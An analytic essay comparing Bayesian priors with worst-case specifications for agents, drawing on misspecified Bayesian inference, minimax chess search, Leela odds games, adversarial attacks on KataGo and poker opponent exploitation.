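Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem in which this fails at realistic sample sizes. The task was to predict a number from up to 50 or 100 measured quantities, of which only the first four mattered. In the models, the noise was equally large everywhere. In the simulated data, about half the points had no noise and lay exactly at zero, while the rest were noisier than average. The noiseless points fell exactly where the best model predicted, so they seemed likely to help.

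Instead, they led Bayes' rule to shift weight towards models that used more and more of the irrelevant quantities, even though the prior gave the best model substantial weight. These models predicted badly. The inference eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 quantities than with 50. When the noise assumption was true, standard Bayesian inference did very well, and the extra quantities made almost no difference.

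Grünwald and van Ommen repaired the method by weakening the influence of the data. They raised the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power $\eta$, where 1 gives the ordinary rule and 0 leaves the prior unchanged, and chose $\eta$ by checking how well each value predicted the next data point. In one example this gave an $\eta$ of about 0.4. Their procedure did far better than the ordinary rule when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

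Grünwald and van Ommen call their own test case "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data cause the same trouble. The ordinary rule also remains a good choice for someone who scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A Bayesian could also argue that the designer should have let the noise vary, which would work if the designer suspected the problem. But when Grünwald and van Ommen kept the wrong model and let a Bayesian method choose the equivalent of $\eta$ from the data, it corrected far too little.

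The designer's mistake was large in total variation. Every model assigned zero probability to an outcome of exactly zero, which happened about half the time, so each was at least 0.5 from the truth on a single observation. Yet "the noise is the same everywhere" is the kind of simple belief that designers write. This is better evidence for the first condition than "guess the bit", though the problem is artificial and involves only predictions, with no policy built on them.

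Owhadi and colleagues studied a different danger, which they call brittleness. They asked how far a conclusion can move when the prior and the model change slightly. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, it moves only slightly. Suppose a bag holds one coin that always lands heads and 101 fair coins. If a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91. If the other coins actually land tails 51% of the time, the correct probability is 0.93. Someone who assumed they were fair and miscounted the bag as 100 coins would still get 0.91.

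They proved, however, that with continuous measurements, two people whose models are arbitrarily close in total variation can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. A simplified calculation shows how. Precise data are improbable under any ordinary hypothesis, so the original belief might give the observed readings a probability of one in a billion. If a millionth of the prior is moved to a strange hypothesis that predicts exactly those readings, then after the data arrive, that hypothesis is a thousand times as probable as everything else combined.

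The trick requires someone to tailor the strange hypothesis to the readings, which a designer who writes the prior in advance does not know. The bound on specification error still applies, because a policy already covers every observation the agent might make. Moving a millionth of the prior reduces average performance by at most $2B$ millionths, even if the conclusion from one particular set of readings is absurd. The bound is less reassuring when there are many observations, because Owhadi and colleagues measure closeness for one observation at a time, and a distance of 0.01 per observation can grow to 0.63 over a hundred.

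Brittleness is also a poor argument for abandoning priors. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), a companion paper, notes that brittleness holds more generally and does not seem to be due mainly to the Bayesian method. A designer who replaced the prior with the set of all priors close to it and took the worst case after seeing the data could end up with almost no guarantee.

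### Priors that ask less of the designer

Bayesians have several ways to write a short prior that does better than independence or uniform odds.

A hierarchical prior is a prior over the settings of another prior. For the twenty doors, the designer can specify that an unknown share is locked, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. After nineteen doors turn out to be locked, the chance that the twentieth is locked is 20/21, or about 95%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior over combinations. This one addition fixes a serious fault, but the prior still treats all doors alike, so it can't represent the fact that the doors on one corridor share a lock.

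In the maximum entropy method, the designer supplies known facts and chooses the distribution that fits them and maximizes the entropy, $-\sum p\log p$, which spreads probability as evenly as the facts allow. If the facts are the failure rates of the three pumps, the result is the independent distribution, and the chance of a triple failure is again one in a million. The designer can include a fact about joint failures, but the method doesn't reveal when such a fact is missing.

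The most ambitious reply is a universal prior, which dates from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It covers every theory that can be written in some programming language and halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of description. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base their proposed "Scientist AI" on this idea. The system would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, averaging over all the theories that fit the data. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the average still gives harm some probability, whereas ordinary training might settle on the theory that predicts no harm.

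This is a serious challenge to the first condition, because the instruction is short and the true theory is very likely on the list. Dennis can't object that it takes too much computing, since his model ignores the computation needed to solve a specification. He could object that the prior is only good after plenty of evidence. A theory that takes 1,000 bits more to write down than a rival starts with odds of $2^{-1000}$ relative to it, and needs about 1,000 observations to which it assigns twice the probability its rival does before the two are equally probable. An agent that has to explore may never get those observations. In the example with safe and risky options, a prior weight of $1/T^2$ was low enough to stop exploration. For a thousand steps, that weight is one in a million, a penalty of only about 20 bits.

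Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights depend on the language in which the designer writes theories, and they leave the choice of language open. Listing all theories is intractable, so they plan to approximate the average with neural networks. Researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on theories that come from narrow domains and are short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. Bengio and colleagues say that larger-scale use remains to be shown.

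The remaining option is to learn the prior from data. Dennis allows a specification to refer to a dataset, so a designer can write "use the distribution these past cases came from", which is as short as any worst-case instruction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove guarantees for agents that learn a prior from earlier, related tasks. How much data this takes depends on what the designer assumes. Estimating an unrestricted distribution over $k$ outcomes to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For the twenty yes-or-no features and a distance of 0.05, that is about 400 million. Structural assumptions can greatly reduce the number, but like every shortcut they risk hidden errors. Past cases also provide little information about situations that people have avoided or that have not yet arisen, and an agent that trusts a learned prior in those situations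 may do as badly as the agent that never tried the risky options.

### Whose uncertainty a prior expresses

All of these replies concern a prior that the designer puts into the agent. Marklund and colleagues point out that researchers also use "prior" to mean the uncertainty of the person who evaluates the design. A prior that the designer chose as a component of the agent is part of what needs evaluating, so it makes little sense to score the agent by it. They therefore define the prior as the designer's own uncertainty, or a third party's. In Dennis's model, the true distribution plays this role, and the written prior is among the things evaluated against it.

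They also separate two sources of the designer's uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of facts about the world. Specification uncertainty remains even when the designer knows all the facts, because writing a program that captures what one knows takes time and effort, and until it is finished the designer can't be sure which program is right. They treat uncertainty about the designer's own preferences as entirely specification uncertainty.

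Specification uncertainty makes the first premise easier to understand. Dennis's designer knows the true distribution but can't write it down, much like someone who could in principle write an accurate simulator but has only an afternoon to do it. The premise sounds paradoxical if knowing a distribution means already having the probabilities.

A Bayesian might suggest giving the agent a prior that honestly expresses this uncertainty too, but the designer would have to write that prior in the same limited time. Marklund and colleagues had to choose one for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with one spot to seek and one to avoid, and they describe their distributions for the starting position and the movement rules as "quite arbitrary". Arbitrary numbers do no harm in an illustration, where nobody will act on them, but they can determine what a deployed agent does.

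Whether the first condition holds therefore depends on the designer's time as well as the problem. A team with a year and a large archive of past cases may be able to write an adequate prior for a task that a single engineer could not write one for in a week.

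## Chess, where both conditions are said to hold

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and leave open only how the opponent will play. A Bayesian designer therefore has to write an opponent model, a belief about how the other player chooses moves. A worst-case designer looks for the policy that does best against its own hardest opponent. Dennis recommends the worst-case approach.

The uncertainty set takes no extra work to write because the rules of chess already determine every legal reply. No opponent who follows the rules can fall outside it.

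### Why chess has a worst-case solution

Chess is finite because the board and pieces allow only finitely many positions, and a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so play can't go on forever. It is also strictly competitive, because one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the two players' payoffs always sum to 1. A real opponent who tries to win is therefore aiming for the agent's worst outcome.

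Finally, both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so a chess policy gains nothing by randomising. In "guess the bit", tossing a coin raised the guarantee because the world was already fixed and could not change in response to the result. A chess opponent, however, sees each move before replying to it, regardless of how the agent chose it.

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position could be defined objectively, without mentioning a "perfect player" or any other psychological notion. Schwalbe and Walker translated his paper and explained its results in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997). White can force a win if there is a set of possible continuations from the position that all end in a win for White within a fixed number of moves and that together cover every choice Black could make. This means that wherever Black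 could have played a different move, the set also includes a winning continuation with that move. White can at least draw if there is a similar set of continuations in which White never loses. If neither set exists, Black can force a win. These definitions don't depend on how Black is likely to play.

Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He claimed that it never needs more moves than there are positions, because a longer win would repeat a position, and White could have made the later move the first time. Dénes König objected in 1927 that Black might not reply the same way both times. László Kalmár soon filled the gap by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. Schwalbe and Walker also correct the common story that Zermelo reasoned backwards from the end of the game. The earliest such proof they found is in a 1944 book by John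 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

By the modern form of Zermelo's theorem, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The score White can guarantee, which game theorists call the value of the game, is therefore 1, 0.5 or 0, though the theorem doesn't determine which. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) extends the result to every two-player game with a finite number of stages, complete information and alternating moves.

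### Minimax search

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a machine could in principle find the value and play accordingly. The method described by Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, is now known as minimax search. The machine first follows every line of play from the current position to the end of the game and records each result. It then works backwards. A position where the agent is to move gets the highest value among the positions one move later, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest. Written as a formula, the value of a position $s$ is

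$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the payoff} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if the agent is to move}\\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions that one legal move can reach. Once the calculation gets back to the current position, the machine plays the move with the highest value.

The maximin instruction takes its minimum over complete opponent policies, while minimax search takes one minimum per position. Both give the same value because an opponent's reply in one position doesn't restrict the replies available in any other, so the worst opponent is one who makes the most damaging reply in every position.

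The full calculation is impractically long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply produce roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs produce $10^{120}$. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A table listing the right move for every position would also be impractical, because it would need about $10^{43}$ entries. Dennis's argument sets these limits aside.

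A practical program has to stop the search after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, using a formula called the evaluation function. Shannon's illustrative version counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king gets 200 points, so that losing it outweighs everything else. The function then subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way.

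The program then applies the same backward calculation to the estimates. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. The lowest estimate is +1 for the first of White's moves, −7 for the second and −6 for the third, so White plays the first. Some replies to the other two moves might leave White far ahead, but they don't affect the choice.

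Where the search stops also matters. If it stops just after White captures a queen and before Black recaptures, White appears to be nine points ahead in an even exchange. Shannon therefore proposed following captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position becomes quiet, looking two to about ten moves ahead and skipping moves that look pointless. He noted that human masters are even more selective. In one experiment, a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

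The guarantee holds only for a full search. A program that stops early can lose from a drawn position if its estimates are wrong. The evaluation function also brings back an assumption about opponents. An exact evaluation would have only three values (win, draw and loss), and for a perfect player the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move. Shannon preferred a graded scale because in practice a player who is a queen ahead wins easily, while one who is a pawn ahead may struggle, a difference that exists only because players make mistakes.

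### Dennis's argument

Dennis says that any simple model of the opponent will fail to play perfect chess, so an agent built to beat that model won't need to play perfect chess either. By contrast, he says, the optimal policy against a worst-case player will work well against any player. He concludes that for the natural ways of setting up the problem, the designer should choose the worst case.

The simplest opponent model picks legal moves at random. Shannon played a few games against it and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. In the game he printed, Black aims a bishop and then the queen at the weak square next to White's king, and White, moving at random, does nothing to stop the attack. An agent built to beat such an opponent needs to know little more than this attack.

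The agent also has little reason to prepare for strong replies. Suppose only one of 30 replies is good at each turn. A random opponent finds five good replies in a row about once in 24 million attempts, so the positions that follow have almost no weight in the agent's expected utility, even though the agent would reach them regularly against a master.

A less crude model can have a similar weakness. If the designer assumes that the opponent always captures the most valuable piece available, the agent's best response is to leave pieces as bait. This fails against an opponent who considers what happens after the capture.

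The claim that an agent "does not need to play perfectly" is still weaker than the first condition, which requires the resulting policy to do badly against the opponents it will actually meet. An agent with a crude model of its opponent might happen to learn sound moves. The argument also has to exclude "the opponent plays perfectly" from the simple models, although the phrase is very short, and a Bayesian would dispute that exclusion.

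The claim about the worst-case policy may mean that the policy always earns at least the value of the game, which is true by definition, or that it earns nearly as much as any policy could against the same opponent. The second condition requires this latter, stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the weaker one.

### A quiet move and a trap

To see the difference, suppose the agent can choose between a quiet move that leads to a certain draw and a trap. The opponent has 30 legal replies to the trap, of which one wins the game for the opponent and the other 29 lose.

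A designer who assumes that the opponent replies at random values the trap at 29/30, or about 0.97, and the quiet move at 0.5, so the agent sets the trap. Under the worst-case specification, the trap is worth 0 because the opponent might find the refutation, so the agent plays the quiet move.

How these choices turn out depends on how often the real opponent finds the refutation.

| Chance that the opponent finds the refutation | Trap earns | Quiet move earns | Error of the random-reply model | Error of the worst-case specification |
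|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (random replies) | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 20% (a beginner) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% (a strong player) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100% (a perfect player) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both of Dennis's conditions hold against the strong player. Acting on the simple belief lowers the score by 0.4, while the worst-case specification doesn't lower it at all. The simple belief is unrealistic in the same way against the beginner, since beginners don't move at random either, but it leads to the better move. The worst-case policy still gets its guaranteed draw, but scores 0.3 less than the better move would.

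The guarantee is therefore a floor under the agent's payoff. Whether the floor is close to the best achievable result depends on the opponent.

A designer often doesn't know which kind of opponent the agent will meet. If a share $b$ of opponents are beginners and the rest are strong, the trap earns $0.8b+0.1(1-b)$ on average, which exceeds 0.5 only if $b$ is more than 4/7, or about 57%. The quiet move is probably right for a program that enters tournaments, but the trap is probably better for one that teaches children at a school club, even if that program's only aim is to score points.

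The value of a draw matters as much as the strength of the opposition. Suppose the designer cares mainly about not losing and rates a draw at 0.9. Under the random-reply model, the trap is still the better move, because it earns 0.97. But with draws valued this highly, the trap is a mistake even against the beginner, where it earns 0.8. The worst-case policy gives up at most 0.1 in this position against any opponent. If the designer instead rates a draw at a third of a win, the policy's error against the beginner rises to 0.47.

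So in this example, the second condition holds only if real opponents are strong or a draw is nearly as good as a win. Dennis doesn't state this restriction, but he may intend it when he refers to the natural ways of setting up chess, since people who build chess programs usually want them to beat strong players.

Here too, only a large error in the designer's beliefs does harm. Against the strong player, if the designer put the chance of a refutation at 55% instead of 90%, the program would still play the quiet move. With only one trap, the designer can fix the model by correcting one number. But a real game can offer new traps at every turn, some with obvious refutations and others with refutations only a master would see. A good opponent model would have to predict which are which, and this is the best reason to think that simple models of chess players fail.

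### Won, drawn and lost positions

The guarantee is most valuable when the agent can force a win. According to Shannon, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine in 1914 that played the endgame of king and rook against king and forced checkmate however its human opponent defended. The machine needed no model of its opponent. It guaranteed a value of 1, the most any policy can achieve, so its specification error was zero against every opponent.

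In a lost position, every move guarantees only 0, so maximin treats them all as equally good. A losing human player tries to complicate the game and hopes for a mistake, but maximin gives no reason to prefer this to allowing immediate checkmate. Zermelo suggested that the losing side should hold out for as many moves as possible, which breaks some of the ties, but the longest defence may not be the one most likely to confuse an opponent.

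Drawn positions lie between these extremes. Suppose the agent has a third option, a safe trap, which draws if the opponent finds the right reply and wins otherwise. It scores 0.9 against the beginner and 0.55 against the strong player, better than the quiet move in both cases. But both moves have a guaranteed value of 0.5, so minimax search with exact values ranks them equally. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing the quiet move would miss easy wins and be no safer. The designer could add a rule for choosing among moves with equal guarantees, but a useful rule would often require some idea of which mistakes opponents tend to make.

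A similar tie arises after the opponent blunders. If chess is a draw with perfect play, two policies that play soundly from the start both guarantee 0.5 from the first move, even if one takes the win after a losing mistake by the opponent and the other settles for a draw. The maximin instruction, applied once to whole policies, therefore allows either. Minimax search chooses the win because it works out the value of each new position as it arises. Shannon observed that a machine with an exact evaluation function would take advantage of any mistake its opponent made. The claim that the worst-case policy works well against any player therefore requires the agent to get the best guarantee from every position it reaches, not only from the starting position.

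### Whether chess is a draw

The guarantee depends on the value of the position, and nobody has proved whether the starting position is won or drawn. Zermelo left the question open and remarked that an exact answer would deprive chess of its character as a game. Computers have since found the exact value of every position with up to seven pieces, but the game starts with 32.

Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. Shannon already thought master games pointed that way, citing a world championship match between José Raúl Capablanca and Alexander Alekhine in which 25 of the 34 games were drawn. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) calls the draw a widely held hypothesis and adds evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Under each of several versions of the rules, the program played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000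 times at one minute per move, and under every version it drew a larger share of the slower games.

If the starting position were a forced win for White, one might expect better play to produce more wins for White and fewer draws. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same program played both sides in these games. If White had a winning plan too deep for the program to find, the games would look the same.

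Shannon gave a short proof that White can always get at least a draw in a slightly different game, in which a player may pass instead of moving. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the mirror image of the position White had. White had no winning move there, so Black has none either. The proof fails for ordinary chess because a player must move even when every move makes the position worse. It therefore remains logically possible that Black can force a win, though hardly anyone expects this.

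If an agent plays White and Black equally often, the worst-case policy guarantees it an average of 0.5 points per game whatever the unknown value of chess is, because if White's guaranteed value is $v$, Black's is $1-v$. If chess is a draw, the policy guarantees half a point with either colour. If White can force a win, the policy is optimal as White and guarantees nothing as Black. In both cases, no policy can average more than 1, so the worst-case policy can fall short of the best possible average by at most half a point per game, and it comes close to that limit only against very weak opponents.

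Even the strongest human players don't always hold the draw. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reports on the first seven games of that year's world championship match. Five were draws. Sindarov, the challenger, won the other two, one of them after Gukesh, the champion, miscalculated in the endgame. If chess is a draw with perfect play, Gukesh must have turned a drawn position into a lost one in each of those two games, and a player who knew the value of every position could have forced a win from there.

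## What game-playing programs show about the second condition

When chess players are mismatched, the stronger one can start without a piece to make the game more even. This is called giving odds. As far as anyone can tell, a player who starts without a queen, a rook or even a knight is in a lost position from the first move, so all moves lose in the worst case and maximin can't choose between them. If the worst-case policy is ever far from optimal in chess, it should be in these games, and programs have now played enough of them to measure how far.

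### Odds chess

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. The project inspired a family of bots that give odds on the website Lichess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers trained a network for these bots using knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. Giving knight odds to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, the new network won 14 of 18 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

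Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a stricter test, with prize money and with the human players gathered in one place to rule out cheating. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed and without a rook. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 0.71 per game. In online blitz at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it scored 0.75 per game over 59 games. The next year Leela played without its queen and its opponents without a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14.

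Online results may overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder setting once they start to win consistently, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse as a result. Neither effect explains the Jerusalem result, where a policy with a guaranteed value of 0 scored 0.71. A designer who specified only maximin could have received a policy that lost every game, with a specification error of at least 0.71.

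One could object that nobody would build such a policy, and that a sensible engine searching for the best moves would also do well. Joshi (2025) tested something close to this in *Search-contempt*. Leela's ordinary search grows a tree of possible continuations and, at each of the opponent's turns, increasingly explores the replies that turn out best. The longer it searches, the closer its estimates come to those of minimax search. Joshi changed only the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits to a position, his version freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies and samples further replies in those proportions. The program therefore models an opponent who chooses after a brief search, while its own moves still get the full search.

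He played both versions at queen odds against the same fixed opponent, varying the number of positions (nodes) searched per move.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra computation eventually made the results of ordinary search worse, because the program found the refutations of its own best traps, but it kept helping when the replies were frozen. Joshi is a single independent researcher and used one opponent, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But he also reports that the change gained the online bots about 150 points against humans on the Elo scale, which rates chess players.

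This is strong evidence against the second condition in lost positions. It also weakens the first condition, since Joshi's opponent model adds only one whole number to an existing program and did far better than the search that came closer to the worst case. A defender of the first condition could rightly reply that the number is of little use without a network trained on a huge collection of games, so the full belief takes a long description. But the designer didn't have to write down any of those games.

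The same belief does harm when the opponent is strong. When Joshi's program played itself from the normal starting position with the freeze effectively off, most games were draws. When the freeze set in after five visits, decisive games became about as common as draws, because both sides tried moves that work only against weak opponents.

### Contempt settings

A setting called contempt lets a user tell a chess engine that its opponent is weaker. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and Lc0 (2023) introduced a version of contempt that adjusts these estimates for the difference between the players' ratings. For knight odds, the developers suggested a difference of 250 Elo points, which in a game without odds corresponds to an expected score of about 0.81 for the stronger player. Another setting, meant for preparing openings, mixes the adjusted estimates with objective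 ones. Raising it makes the engine play more aggressively and eventually recklessly.

Contempt is about as short as an opponent model can be, and it worked up to a point. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that, with ordinary networks, the quality of play fell quickly as more material was missing. Play was worst with missing bishops, which the network seemed to evaluate as though they were still on the board. The developers needed specially trained networks to go further. The network misjudged unfamiliar positions, but the belief that the opponent makes mistakes was correct, so this failure supports the first condition less than it appears to.

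A less obvious error in the opponent model did lose Leela points in Jerusalem. The bots' settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on. Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2321 against the whole field but 2417 against the titled players. The assumption about opponents' strength was wrong for much of the field, but Leela still scored far above the guarantee by acting on it.

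Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. The engine author cosmobobak extends the point to level positions and distinguishes two meanings of "optimal chess". A minimax-optimal player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and chooses arbitrarily among the remaining moves. An expected-value-optimal player maximises the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing against the actual opponent, and will play a theoretical blunder if that opponent won't punish it.

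He expects the minimax-optimal player to draw with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, because nearly every opening move keeps the draw and choosing among them arbitrarily creates no problems for Stockfish. He expects the other player to win by steering for positions that Stockfish handles badly. He guesses that the two would be thousands of Elo points apart against Stockfish, though nobody has measured this because nobody can build either player. If he is right, the worst-case policy can be far from optimal even against a very strong opponent, because that opponent may still have weaknesses that a fitted policy can exploit.

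### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has such a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

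The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, until the team added a rule against early passing. The second adversary instead got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

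KataGo still lost most games to the adversary when it searched more positions. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

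These losses matter because KataGo learns by self-play, which in idealised forms converges on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player game with opposed interests, each player's equilibrium policy is a worst-case policy. KataGo has trained by self-play for years, yet it has almost no worst-case guarantee, since an opponent exists that beats it nearly every time.

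KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

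| Defence | New adversary | Adversary's wins | Positions searched by KataGo or its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (late 2023) | A new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More training on ring positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | The last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
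| A different kind of neural network | A ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences stopped the attacks they were trained on and made new attacks harder to produce. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games once the defended program searched 4,096 positions. But every defence lost to some new adversary, usually one that used a new form of the ring trick, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues think that training against many more attacks, or with methods that maintain a varied population of opponents, might work. No defence published since then appears to have solved the problem.

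An exact worst-case policy would have no weakness of this kind, so the attacks are no evidence against the second condition as Dennis states it. But they are a strong reason not to apply the condition to a program that is only trained towards the worst case. The earlier bound on specification error uses the guaranteed value, so a designer who assumed that KataGo had the guarantee of perfect play would get the bound badly wrong. How much this matters depends on the opponents, since most people who play KataGo don't know the trick and lose.

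The first condition gets more support, because KataGo and its adversary were each trained with a narrow belief about the opponent and fail badly outside it. Self-play uses a simple opponent model, in which the opponent plays as the program itself does. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this narrowness is why KataGo never learned to judge rings correctly. The adversary's opponent model, built from KataGo's own network, is accurate enough to beat KataGo almost every time, but its policy collapses against an amateur who plays ordinary moves.

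In July 2026, KataGo also lost to a human playing more conventionally. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. According to IBTimes' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin lost the first game only because he made a serious error in one corner after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. In the deciding game, he concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fights. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports his view that the program's weakness is being too perfect, since it takes no desperate risks even when behind. Three games and one player's impression are weak evidence, but Leela's odds networks avoid this fault because their developers trained them to play opponents who make mistakes.

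### Poker

In small poker games, researchers can compute both the worst-case guarantee and how much a player loses by giving it up. Leduc hold'em, a common test game, has two players and six cards. *StratFormer* (2026) describes computing an equilibrium policy for it that even a perfect opponent could exploit by less than a millionth of a betting unit. This worst-case policy's guarantee covers every possible opponent, but only because the two players' interests are opposed, unlike in games with a partner.

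A player who never leaves the equilibrium gives up winnings against a weak opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the best-response gain as the most any policy could earn against that opponent minus the value of the game. The player can give up at most this amount, which is the earlier bound on the worst-case policy's error, applied to poker. But fitting a policy to the opponent exposes the player to losses if the opponent model is wrong or the opponent changes tactics.

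Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2007, the restricted Nash response. The designer supplies an opponent model and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The algorithm solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $c$ and otherwise plays freely to beat the agent. At $c=0$ the result is the equilibrium policy, and at $c=1$ it is the best response to the model. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the method is equivalent to choosing the best response to the model from among the policies that risk no more than some fixed amount. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) states that, for a given $c$, no other policy offers a better trade-off.

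Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the model predicts rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time, and scissors a quarter of the time.

| Policy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One-third each (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 43%, rock 33%, scissors 23% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
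| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The third policy achieves two-thirds of the possible gain while risking one-third of the possible loss. The restricted Nash response is the equilibrium policy when $c$ is below 2/3, the third policy when $c$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always playing paper when $c$ is above 8/9. A designer therefore has to be fairly confident in the model before leaving the equilibrium, and very confident before giving up all protection.

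Safe opponent exploitation goes further and allows no expected loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how to do this over repeated games. The agent tracks how much it has gained in expectation from the opponent's mistakes, ignoring lucky cards, and risks only that amount to exploit the opponent. If the mistakes have been worth 3 chips, the agent can adopt a policy that might lose 3 chips on average against a perfect opponent, and its overall guarantee still holds. In rock-paper-scissors the total stays at zero, because every opponent breaks even against the equilibrium policy. Poker offers more chances, since a player who folds an unbeatable hand loses money even to an opponent who isn't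 looking for mistakes.

Programs can also learn to exploit opponents without such a guarantee. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker program that won more than a baseline program did from every weak opponent tested, and in Leduc poker nearly broke even against the equilibrium policy. Breaking even against that policy is only weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even against the equilibrium policy, but it loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. A fair test of safety needs an adversary trained to find the program's weaknesses, as in Go.

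In full-sized poker, nobody can compute the equilibrium exactly. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with a lower threshold, the worst payoff that the program's approximate policy could suffer, and exploit opponents only when doing so doesn't risk a payoff below it. Programs that approximate an equilibrium have beaten professionals, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the approximation can be very good. These wins don't establish the second condition, because a policy fitted to those professionals might have won much more. Poker moderately supports the first condition, because a best response to a wrong model can lose heavily, but mainly to opponents who notice and exploit the error.

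## Could a prior produce the same policy?

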